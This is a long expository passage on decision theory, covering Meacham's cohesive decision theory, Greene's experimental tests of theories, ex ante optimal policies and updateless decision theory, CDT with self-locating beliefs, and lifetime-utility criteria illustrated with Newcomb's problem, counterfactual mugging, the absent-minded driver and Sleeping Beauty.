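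Meacham calls his own proposal cohesive decision theory. A decision problem, in his sense, consists of an agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every decision problem, so it is a kind of policy. Its score, which he calls its cohesive expected utility, is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
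|---|---|
| CS | The comprehensive strategy that the agent is scoring |
| wᵢ | One possible world, meaning one complete way things could go |
| ic | The agent's initial credences |
| ic(wᵢ : CS) | How probable that world is, by her initial credences, if she follows the strategy |
| iu(wᵢ) | How good that world is by her initial utilities |
| Σ | The sum over all possible worlds |

The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act that strategy assigns to her current problem. The colon stands for the troublesome "if" in the usual formula for expected utility. Meacham lets readers interpret this "if" as either EDT or CDT does.

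On the evidential reading, the strategies that matter in Newcomb's problem differ only in whether they assign one box or two. If the predictor is 99% reliable according to the agent's initial credences, one-boxing scores $990,000 on average and two-boxing scores $11,000. She therefore takes one box, even if she never made a plan or heard of the game beforehand. She also takes one box when both are transparent and full, whereas users of EDT take both. Meacham admits that many people will find her choice counterintuitive. In Arntzenius's baseball case, she ignores the predictor's announcement and backs the Yankees, as she would have bound herself to do before hearing it.

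The causal reading gives a less definite answer. A one-boxing strategy has good effects only if the agent adopts it before the predictor makes her prediction, so its score depends on how probable the agent's initial credences make that. Greene thinks there may be no fact about what that probability is.

Meacham's theory uses people's initial credences only to rank strategies. One might object that people should act on what they believe now, not on what they believed at the start. Meacham replies that users of his theory do take account of what they have learned, because their current credences are part of the decision problem. A good strategy can therefore assign "take an umbrella" to someone who believes it is raining and "leave it at home" to someone who doesn't.

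It is harder to say what the initial credences are. They might be the first credences the agent ever had, but Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to give those so much authority. He prefers to understand them as the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Another possibility is to use the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

Since she may not know her initial credences, Meacham also gives a version for an agent who is uncertain about them:

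CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ).

Here cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that icᵢ was her initial credence function, and u gives her current utilities. She scores the strategy once for each candidate and averages the scores, weighting each by her credence in that candidate. If she is 70% confident in a candidate on which the strategy scores 100 and 30% confident in one on which it scores 20, its overall score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

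All of these scores assume that the agent will always follow the strategy. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so his theory advises her to go, even though she expects to drink. Users of EDT in her position stay at home. This is a serious problem if we want advice for people who sometimes fail to do what their theory recommends.

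### Testing theories by experiment

Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory gives special authority to the agent's point of view at the moment of choice. Greene (2018) argues that the alternatives to standard theory had lacked a way to test whether their users really do best. He calls a theory "success-first" if its purpose is to connect rationality more closely with success. He thinks we should choose between such theories by their results and look for the principles behind them afterwards.

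Greene takes this attitude from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two strangers in separate rooms must each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they give the same answer. Neither answer is better in itself, so conventional game theory recommends picking at random, which wins half the time. Real people do better, because a large majority say "heads". If 80% say it, two strangers match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Schelling thought the best rule players can find for such a game is a rational rule, however they justify it.

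In a drug trial, the researcher changes the drug, which is the independent variable, and measures the patients' health, which is the dependent variable. Greene proposes to test decision theories in the same way, but with thought experiments.

1. Make the decision theory the independent variable, and not the act.
2. Describe the agent's beliefs about her situation in as much detail as the problem requires, including her beliefs about what causes what.
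3. Imagine a setting in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her credences match the real chances.
4. Work out the average payoff for the users of each theory in that setting.

The third step is easy to overlook because most descriptions of Newcomb's problem leave it out. In the original version, Nozick asks the reader to imagine having enormous confidence in the predictor. That confidence might be misplaced, so it doesn't determine what anyone will be paid. When philosophers say that one-boxers get richer, they are already imagining a setting in which the confidence is not misplaced. Greene calls such a setting an idealized experimental resolution.

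He makes the beliefs accurate because he doesn't want to blame a theory for its users' mistakes. A flu treatment isn't a failure just because it does nothing for people who wrongly believe they have the flu. For the same reason, he assumes that users can carry out any calculation their theory requires, and he leaves out cases that reward or punish people for the name of their theory. Without the assumption about calculation, one can ask which theory works best for people with limited time and ability, and the ranking may be different.

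Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns decision theories to thousands of people who will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor then studies them. The predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box for nearly everyone whose theory recommends one-boxing and almost no one else, so users of one-boxing theories do better on average. Users of theories that recommend one-boxing when both boxes are transparent also do better in that version, because nearly everyone whose theory recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the million is visible finds the million there.

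If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as users of CDT want, two-boxing wins in both versions. A user of CDT can accept all these results and insist that only the experiment on acts matters.

In the smoking lesion, the agent believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. If she is right, assigning theories at random will spread the lesion evenly among the groups using each theory. Smokers then average $1,000 more than refrainers, whatever the proportion with the lesion, so theories that recommend smoking are best by this definition.

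| Independent variable | What the experimenter holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, both boxes full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Whatever the act does not cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Act | Whatever the act gives no evidence about | One box | Both boxes | Refrain (standard telling) |
| Theory | Whatever the theory does not cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

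The first row matches CDT's recommendations, the second EDT's, and the third FDT's, although FDT's users don't choose by asking what their theory causes. Greene regards FDT as a promising candidate but leaves open how well it would perform across a wider range of experiments.

Greene's method also gives answers where an experiment on acts may be impossible. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city Death has predicted he will choose. As soon as he inclines toward one city, he has reason to think he would be safer in the other. His beliefs about what each act would cause therefore keep shifting, so he has no settled beliefs to make accurate. In the experiment on theories, if Death is almost never wrong, nearly everyone dies whichever theory they use, and no theory wins. If the man can also pay $1 to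 let a coin decide, and Death can't predict the coin, half of those who pay survive, so theories that recommend paying win easily.

### Limits of the experiments

Greene suspects that no theory is best in every suitable experiment. Suppose that, in a second experiment alongside Newcomb's problem, a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects would take both boxes if they ever faced Newcomb's problem, whichever theory leads them to do so. Theories that win the Newcomb experiment lose this one. Greene accepts that a theory's success is relative to the experiment. On his account, which falls well short of proving that one theory is right, the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in the experiment at hand, and a theory is a better guide the more often it outperforms its rivals in the experiments under study.

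Greene also excludes some versions of Newcomb's problem. His experiment begins when the agent is able to adopt a decision theory, and it measures only what happens after that. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have influenced the prediction. Comparing one-boxers with two-boxers would then test whatever process produced them, and Greene doesn't think it would measure how rationally they decide.

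The exclusion makes little difference to the familiar versions of the problem. In Joyce's retelling, the psychologist predicts on Friday what an adult will do on Monday, and the adult's theory can easily affect what he finds. But users of EDT, FDT and UDT take one box however early the prediction came, and Greene's experiments don't support that choice in the earliest cases. Meacham, by contrast, counts those cases against CDT. Even a CDT user who could bind herself to any plan would take both boxes if the predictor had acted before her birth, and she would expect to get only $1,000.

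Greene couldn't easily include these cases after all. If an experimenter assigned theories at random after the predictor had filled the boxes, the million would be equally common among one-boxers and two-boxers, and the two-boxers would average $1,000 more. A prediction made before birth is like the smoking lesion in that it correlates with the agent's choice, but her theory doesn't affect it. If Greene credited one-boxers with the million anyway, he would have to explain why he doesn't credit people who don't smoke with their better health. A user of FDT can answer that the prediction came from a model of her decision procedure and the lesion didn't. But Greene's experiments measure only causal effects, and that difference isn't causal.

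People who change their minds create a further difficulty. Suppose a predictor studies a woman at twenty, when she uses CDT, and leaves the opaque box empty. At thirty she switches to a theory that recommends one-boxing, and at forty she faces the boxes. An experiment that begins when she switches counts against her new theory, because it costs her $1,000 and can't fill the box, but one that begins before she turned twenty favors it, because using it from the start would almost certainly have brought her the million. Greene starts when an agent can adopt a theory, but this woman could have adopted one at either time. His account therefore has to specify a starting date, for the same reason that Gauthier's did.

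## Choosing a complete policy before any evidence arrives

Unlike Greene and Gauthier, someone who ranks policies by the prior doesn't have to specify a starting date. The prior is a set of probabilities, not a moment in time, so she can take into account a predictor's response to a policy even if the predictor acted before the agent was born.

### A formula for ex ante optimality

Score each policy p by

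V(p) = Σ prior(w) × u(w, p).

The sum runs over possible worlds. For each world w, prior(w) is its probability before any evidence arrives, and u(w, p) is how well things turn out there if the agent follows p. A policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher score.

Here the policy affects how good each world is, rather than how probable it is as in Meacham's formula, so a world can include only things that don't depend on the agent's policy. Newcomb's problem has two such worlds, one where the predictor predicts the agent's choice correctly (probability 0.99) and one where she predicts it wrongly (0.01). The world and the policy together determine what is in box B, and the scores are the usual $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

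In everyday decisions, ranking complete policies leads to the same choices as updating on the evidence and then choosing the best act. Suppose a woman will see either clouds or a clear sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella. How well she does under clouds depends only on the act her policy assigns to clouds. Her policy's expected utility is therefore the sum of a cloudy part and a clear part, which she can maximize separately. The cloudy part is the probability of clouds multiplied by the expected utility of her act given clouds, so the act that maximizes this part also maximizes expected utility given clouds.

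In the LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) describes two kinds of case in which the methods can lead to different choices. In the first, a forgetful agent faces the same decision twice without knowing it. In the second, something in the world responds to what the agent would do in a situation that she hasn't reached and may never reach. AlephNeil compares such predictors to telepathic robots.

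### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai presented his theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* as a design for an AI's decision procedure. A program S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. Dai represents the possible worlds as other programs that run S. For each output it might return on X, S works out how those programs would run, and it then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The probabilities of the programs serve as the prior.

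These probabilities never change. If a program never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return on X, then it adds the same amount to the score of every output, so it doesn't affect which output S chooses. This usually has the same effect as ruling the program out on the evidence.

Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The higher the probability she gave to the color that comes up, the higher her score. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An agent who updates in the ordinary way states the same probabilities.

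In the 2009 version, S chooses an output only for the input it has received. The game in which an agent must answer "$10" or "$20" shows why ranking complete plans is safer. A commenter on Dai's post suggested picturing such a plan as a giant table of the best responses to every possible input, which the agent's designer would have written if given enough time. The agent returns the entry for its present input.

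### Counterfactual mugging before and after the toss

Two worlds matter in counterfactual mugging, and Omega's prediction is always right.

| World | Prior | Payoff if the policy is to pay on tails | Payoff if the policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |

The policy of paying therefore scores

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing scores nothing. Once an agent has seen tails and updated, heads has a probability of 0 and tails a probability of 1, so paying is worth −$100.

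The sum doesn't split as it did for the umbrella, because the payoff on heads depends on the act the policy assigns to tails. An agent who updates on tails stops counting the heads row, which accounts for most of her policy's expected value. Someone who refuses to pay denies that a payoff in a world she knows isn't real is a reason to hand over $100.

Dai allows Omega to make mistakes, as long as it is sufficiently more likely to predict payment for an agent who would pay than for one who would refuse. If Omega is equally accurate for both kinds of agent, paying scores higher whenever its accuracy is above 50.5%.

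### The absent-minded driver

Forgetfulness can cause a similar conflict without any predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to take the second exit off the highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded, and when he reaches an exit he can't tell whether it is the first or the second.

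He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he won't know which is which. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at any junction he reaches. He then takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

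The expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing along the way can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice without knowing it.

The driver sets off with this plan and reaches a junction. Let a be the probability he gives to its being the first. If he now reconsiders p for this junction and any later one, his expected payoff is

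a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = (7a − 3)/6a, or at 0 if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if a = 1, and it would be odd for him to be certain that he is at the first junction. On 300 such trips, he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times, so it seems natural to set a at 300/500, or 0.6. The best p is then 1/3. He now wants to exit twice as often as he had planned, although he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction and his preferences haven't changed.

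The new plan isn't stable either. If he continued only a third of the time, 75% of the junctions he reached would be first junctions, and with a = 0.75 the best p is 1/2. If he keeps adjusting his beliefs and his plan to fit each other, he settles at p = 4/9. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.33 his original plan was worth.

In this calculation, the driver changes what he does at both junctions but holds fixed a belief about his location that depends on what he does at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider treating the driver at each junction as a separate self, who controls only that junction and takes the rest of his behavior as given. Suppose he expects to follow the original plan elsewhere. Passing the first exit is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and with a = 0.6 his options are worth

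exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6,

continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He has no reason to depart from the plan, but this depends on how he forms his self-locating beliefs. AlephNeil mentions an alternative rule, which is to pick a trip at random and then pick one of the junctions reached on it at random. A third of the trips include only the first junction and the rest include both, so this rule gives a = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The separate self then prefers to continue, and the plan fails again.

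| Probability that this is the first junction | Best p for this junction and any later one | Best choice for this junction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | Continue (2 against 0) |
| 2/3 | 5/12 | Continue (1.67 against 1.33) |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | Either (1.6 each) |

Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox, and several replies denied that it was one. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but find no inconsistency between them. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the problem to the way the example is modeled, and recommends models in which an agent never meets two indistinguishable decisions on the same path. The driver's plan has an expected payoff of 4/3 whoever is right, because V(p) doesn't depend on his beliefs about which junction he has reached.

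### How a user of CDT could arrive at the same policy

AlephNeil suggests that a predictor who responds to the agent's policy is equivalent to another moment at which the agent herself chooses, not knowing which moment she is in. An agent facing such a predictor would then be in much the same position as the driver. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) develop a related idea and ask when it leads users of CDT to the ex ante optimal policy.

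In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor simulates the agent, who can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. A user of CDT who thinks the two equally likely calculates that one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

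A probability just over 1 in 1,001 that she is the simulation would be enough, provided that she would care about the real agent's winnings if she were.

The same reasoning works in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent being told that it landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" may then think she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is again $4,950.

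What the agent should believe is less obvious if the predictor is only 75% accurate. Cooper and colleagues suppose that this predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills box B at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, since a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice without remembering any earlier waking.

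"Thirders" weight each possible moment of choice by how often it can be expected to occur. The three moments here, one on heads and two on tails, have equal weight, so the agent has a 1/3 probability of being the simulation. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the two tails moments, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/4. Both methods lead a user of CDT to take one box, but only thirding agrees with the ex ante ranking when box A holds more money.

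| Advantage of one-boxing | From the prior | CDT with thirding | CDT with halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in box A | $499,000 | $332,667 | $249,250 |
| $400,000 in box A | $100,000 | $66,667 | −$50,000 |

The agent chooses 1.5 times on average, and the thirder's figures are the ex ante figures divided by 1.5, so the two sets of figures always favor the same option. Piccione and Rubinstein proved more generally that if the agent's choices affect the world only through moments at which she, or an exact copy of her, chooses, then a thirder who uses CDT could follow any ex ante optimal policy.

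In the version of CDT that Cooper and colleagues use, an agent "could follow" a policy if, expecting to follow it, she sees no causal advantage in acting otherwise when she decides. The absent-minded driver's original plan meets this condition when a = 0.6.

### Extending the result beyond exact copies

Many predictors don't copy the agent, and neither do people who merely think like her. Cooper and colleagues describe Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each either cooperate by staying silent or testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does.

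Let p now be the probability that Dorothea cooperates. She believes that Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Cooper and colleagues call F a dependence function. This one has the same effect as a Theodora who simulates Dorothea three times at each waking, then with probability 5/6 does what most of the simulations did, and otherwise does the opposite. With two wakings, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in Dorothea's position assigns probability 1/7 to being real.

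Not every dependence function has an exact equivalent of this kind, so Cooper and colleagues compare four approaches.

| Approach | What the agent believes | Condition on the dependence function |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | A fixed number of simulations reproduces the whole function | It is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients |
| Approximation in the limit | More and more simulations reproduce the function ever more closely | It is continuous |
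| Local simulation | Simulations reproduce the effect of small changes to the policy she expects to follow | It is differentiable |
| Generalized generalized thirding | There need be no simulations, and she may be any part of the world that depends on her policy, weighted roughly by how strongly it responds | It is differentiable |

A continuous function has no jumps, and a differentiable function also has a definite slope at every point. The theorems for exact simulation, local simulation and generalized generalized thirding all show that a policy is acceptable to CDT if and only if moving it slightly toward any single act would not, to a first approximation, raise its ex ante expected utility. Ex ante optimal policies always meet this condition, since no change could raise their ex ante expected utility.

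In another version of the story, Dorothea has taken a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora's dependence function contains a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. The ex ante optimal policy is always to cooperate. With one choice of weights, generalized generalized thirding gives Dorothea a probability of 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora at one of her wakings. If she is herself, cooperating loses 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance of joint cooperation by 0.2, which is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Cooperating is therefore better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 in expectation, so CDT also recommends it.

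### Other policies that pass the same test

The theorems guarantee that the best policy is acceptable to CDT, but other policies may be acceptable too. In the first version of the twins' problem, Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and three policies are acceptable to CDT.

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante expected utility | Rank among all policies |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.88 | About 2.19 | Best |
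| 0 | About 2.08 | A local peak |
| About 0.36 | About 1.68 | Worst |

The worst policy passes because the curve is flat at its lowest point as well as at its highest. If Dorothea expects to cooperate 36% of the time, she sees no causal advantage in doing anything else, so she could keep using the worst policy. She needs another rule for choosing among acceptable policies. She could pick the one with the highest ex ante score, but then the score would determine her choice, when her self-locating beliefs were supposed to determine it.

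Approximation in the limit has a similar weakness. Cooper and colleagues show that adding small enough wiggles to the approximations lets almost any policy pass the test at every stage, even though the approximations still converge on the true function. Ex ante optimal policies differ from the others in that, for any choice of approximations, some sequence of acceptable policies converges on them.

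The results also need the dependence to be continuous. A predictor who fills a box only for agents who are certain to take one box would break this condition, because even the smallest chance of two-boxing would completely change the predictor's response. For some problems with such jumps, Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the ex ante optimal policy acceptable to CDT. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of her that might exist, treats her choice as making that copy more likely to choose the same way, and gives no probability to being in situations that can't arise.

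They also assume that the agent and her copies randomize independently. Suppose she can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has simulated her and put $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor picked a box at random. If she chooses a box by tossing a coin independent of the simulation's, she finds the $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But if her coin always lands the same way as the simulation's, she never finds the $3 and does best to buy nothing. A user of CDT still wants to buy, because whatever she believes about the simulation, one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to hold the $3 if she is the real agent. Changing her self-locating beliefs doesn't stop her from wanting to buy.

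Even where the theorems apply, a user of CDT may reject the beliefs they rely on. If the predictor works from brain scans and simulates nobody, the agent seems to have good evidence that she is real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything she expects to act exactly as she does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. That is a substantial claim about personal identity, and a user of CDT who rejects it will still take both boxes. Users of FDT don't need the claim, because they think one decision fixes both the prediction and the act, whereas in the simulation approach the agent affects only one or the other.

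### What the formula leaves open

An evaluator needs values for u(w, p) to apply the formula, and these depend on what she thinks would change if the agent followed another policy. For example, suppose Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent is born. One-boxing then scores higher than two-boxing for an evaluator who conditions on policies, as Cooper and colleagues do, but not for one who counts only what a policy causes from birth onward.

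The smoking lesion raises the same difficulty. AlephNeil argues that users of UDT smoke because they choose as if writing their own decision procedure from scratch. That assumption excludes a lesion that has already determined part of the procedure. If they leave out the correlation between the lesion and their choice, smoking scores higher. One reader objected that changing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating". An evaluator who used the same formula but kept the correlation and conditioned on the policy would recommend not smoking.

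Dai doesn't say how to work out these dependencies either. He assigns the task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and regards reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an unsolved problem. The best policy also depends on a prior, which the theory doesn't supply. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose prior gave heads a probability below 1 in 101 would find it optimal ex ante to refuse.

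## Expected lifetime utility across everyone who uses a theory

The formula for ex ante optimality scores one agent's policy. To compare decision theories in a similar way, an evaluator has to score the lives of the people who use them. She could imagine that she is about to live the life of someone who uses a given theory, without knowing whose, and work out her expected lifetime utility. According to the lifetime criterion, the right theory is the one that gives her the highest expected lifetime utility.

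In symbols, the score of a theory T is

L(T) = Σ prior(w) × A(w, T).

The sum again runs over possible worlds, and A(w, T) is the average lifetime utility of the people who use T in world w.

The philosopher William MacAskill comes close to this wording in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He collects the different ways Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT's success and concludes that they are mostly looking for the theory that, if an agent runs it, "will produce the most utility over their lifetime". He states this standard in order to criticize it. Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition of "utility achieved" refers to the average an agent would get by facing the same problem repeatedly. They also admit that they don't yet know, on a formal level, what makes a decision theory optimal.

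Yudkowsky and Soares say that people of every school would be glad to hear that their daughter uses FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. This is the lifetime criterion applied to a single user, except that a parent may know things the daughter doesn't. As MacAskill points out, a parent who knew what was in Newcomb's opaque box would hope that she used CDT. Someone who doesn't know which user they will be lacks this extra information.

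Abram Demski offers a more exact standard in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He says UDT gets the most utility in the sense that it has the highest expected utility under its own prior. This standard covers one agent, and extending it to all of a theory's users requires further choices.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) makes some of these choices easier to see by representing a decision problem as a computer program that takes a policy as input and returns a utility. The best policy is the one for which the program returns the highest utility. In one example, an agent and her identical twin must each cooperate or defect. The program runs the same policy for both and returns 10 if they cooperate and −5 if they defect.

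These numbers are one twin's payoffs. If both twins count as users, the program could return their average, which is 10 or −5, or their total, which is 20 or −10. Cooperating scores higher either way, because there are two users whatever they do. Averages and totals can give different rankings only when the number of users varies. The evaluator must also decide whether to include people who might have used the theory but never existed, and whether to include every user or only those who reach a particular choice.

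### Counting everyone or only the survivors

In Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose that surviving is worth $1,000,000, dying is worth nothing and the fare is $1,000. The driver judges everyone with 99% accuracy, so she rescues 99 of every 100 people who would pay and one of every 100 who would refuse. Payers average

0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010,

and refusers average

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

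If the evaluator looks only at people who reach the city, she gets the opposite ranking.

| Who counts | Payers' average | Refusers' average | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the driver meets | $989,010 | $10,000 | Payers, by $979,010 |
| Survivors only | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refusers, by $1,000 |

The survivors' average leaves out 99 of every 100 refusers but only 1 of every 100 payers. People who died in the desert used a decision theory too, so an evaluator who applies the lifetime criterion must include them.

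If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, payers do better than refusers on average across all users whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a driver who is right 70% of the time. Payers then lose an average of $300,700, and refusers lose $700,000.

Demski defends the wider count with a rule about how to state decision problems. He thinks anyone who describes a problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. Evaluators should score agents on how well they deal with the entire construction. The driver's prediction is part of how hitchhikers get to the city, so the people she leaves behind affect the score.

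Suppose an experimenter instead picked people at random, put them in the city and asked each for $1,000. The experimenter would leave nobody in the desert, and people who refused would end up $1,000 better off. If he had also given them false memories of a rescue, they couldn't tell which construction they were in. The evaluator therefore can't score the choice from a description of what the agent sees in the city.

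Most people will never meet such a driver. If one user in a million does, being willing to pay raises a theory's average by only about 98 cents per user. This still puts the theory ahead of a rival if users of both do equally well in the rest of their lives. Whether they do depends on what other problems they face.

### Why a total needs a meaningful zero

An evaluator who includes only survivors might add up their utilities instead of averaging them. The 99 survivors among 100 payers have a total of $98,901,000, while the one survivor among 100 refusers has $1,000,000, so payers are ahead again.

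But this result depends on where she puts zero. Suppose she counts death as −$1,000,000 and surviving without paying as 0. The differences between the outcomes are the same as before, but the surviving payers now have a total of −$99,000 and the surviving refuser has 0, so refusers have the higher total.

In ordinary decision theory, it doesn't matter where zero is on the utility scale, because adding the same amount to every outcome raises the expected utility of every option equally. It does matter when an evaluator adds up utility across people and the number of people she includes depends on which theory they use. She then needs a reason for choosing one zero over another. For example, she could assign 0 to a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

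### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a ticket

Averages can also be ambiguous when some worlds contain more users than others. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, which presents a theory of how to act when uncertain about who or where one is, Stuart Armstrong (2017) discusses a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which no woman exists at the start. If a fair coin lands heads, a machine creates one person. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. Each person wakes up without knowing how the coin landed.

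Here halfers give heads a probability of 1/2, while thirders give it 1/3 because two of the three possible people are in the tails world. Halfers also need a reference class, the set of people in each world from which they treat themselves as randomly chosen.

Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for settling what these people should do. If someone guesses "tails" every time she wakes, she will be right in half the experiments but on two-thirds of the wakings. We can count either way, so neither frequency shows what she ought to believe. We can't infer her probabilities from her choices either, because a halfer who uses EDT generally acts the same way as a thirder who uses CDT.

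In anthropic decision theory, the agent therefore relies on facts that both sides accept: the coin's ordinary probability, her utility function and the copies being identical. Armstrong describes the theory as a version of UDT and FDT for problems of this kind. He extends it to agents who aren't identical through "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are linked that become true if the agents hold them. He claims that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal account of rationality.

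To apply the theory, we need to know how much the copies care about one another. Suppose each can buy a ticket for x dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The copies think alike, so either all of them buy or none do.

| What the copies care about | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value of buying | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total for all copies | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 |
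| The average for the copies in their world | −x | 1 − x | 0.5 − x | 1/2 |

Copies who care about total utility will bet like thirders, and copies who care about average utility will bet like halfers. Both groups use only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2.

The formula for L(T) averages within each world, so someone using it would value the ticket at 1/2. But the idea behind the lifetime criterion was that the evaluator doesn't know which user she will be, and she might express this by giving every possible user the same weight, adjusted only for the probability of that user's world. Her score would then be the expected total divided by the expected number of users,

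(1 − 1.5x) ÷ 1.5 = 2/3 − x,

which makes the ticket worth 2/3. Imagining that one doesn't know which user one will be is therefore not enough to settle the price. The evaluator also needs to know whether to pick a world first and then a user, or to pick from all the possible users at once.

The answer also depends on whether one person or two buy the tails tickets. In the usual version of Sleeping Beauty, the same woman wakes on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. Her lifetime utility then includes both tails tickets, so a ticket is worth 2/3 even to someone who averages over lives within each world. If the two tickets belonged to different people, a ticket would be worth only 1/2 to the same evaluator.

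Armstrong regards the two versions as variants of a single problem that differ in how much the agents care about one another. He also points out that selfishness has no clear meaning when someone has lost her memory or been copied. Accounts differ on whether a selfish woman on Monday would care about what she gets on Tuesday.

More oddly, averaging within each world makes the highest price the copies should pay depend on users who gain and lose nothing. Suppose that eight other people use the same theory in both worlds, and that nobody offers them tickets. If the copies buy, the average for all the users changes by −x/9 on heads and by 2(1 − x)/10 on tails. Buying is then worthwhile at any price up to 9/14, or about 0.64. With 98 such people instead of eight, the highest price is about 0.66.

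Armstrong connects the reference class with the people the agent cares about. If the agent cares about the bystanders as much as she does about her copies, it makes some sense for her to include them. It is harder to see why someone comparing decision theories should let bystanders affect the price. Dividing the expected total by the expected number of users avoids this, because adding bystanders then leaves the price at 2/3. This is a good reason to prefer that kind of average when a theory doesn't affect how many users there are.

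### Theories that affect how many users exist

Suppose a doctor can create people, but creates someone only if she predicts that the person would later pay her $1,000. She is right 99% of the time, and each life is worth $1,000,000 before any payment. This case is like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that people who are predicted not to pay never exist, instead of dying in the desert.

| Per 100 people the doctor considers creating | If all would pay | If all would refuse |
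|---|---|---|
| People she creates | 99 | 1 |
| Average for the people she creates | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total for the people she creates | $98,901,000 | $1,000,000 |

Among people who exist, refusers now have the higher average. In the desert, the refusers who died lowered that average, but here their counterparts never exist. Dividing the expected total by the expected number of users doesn't help, because the averages in the table are already calculated that way. An evaluator who relies on these averages will favor a theory that prevents nearly all of its potential users from existing.

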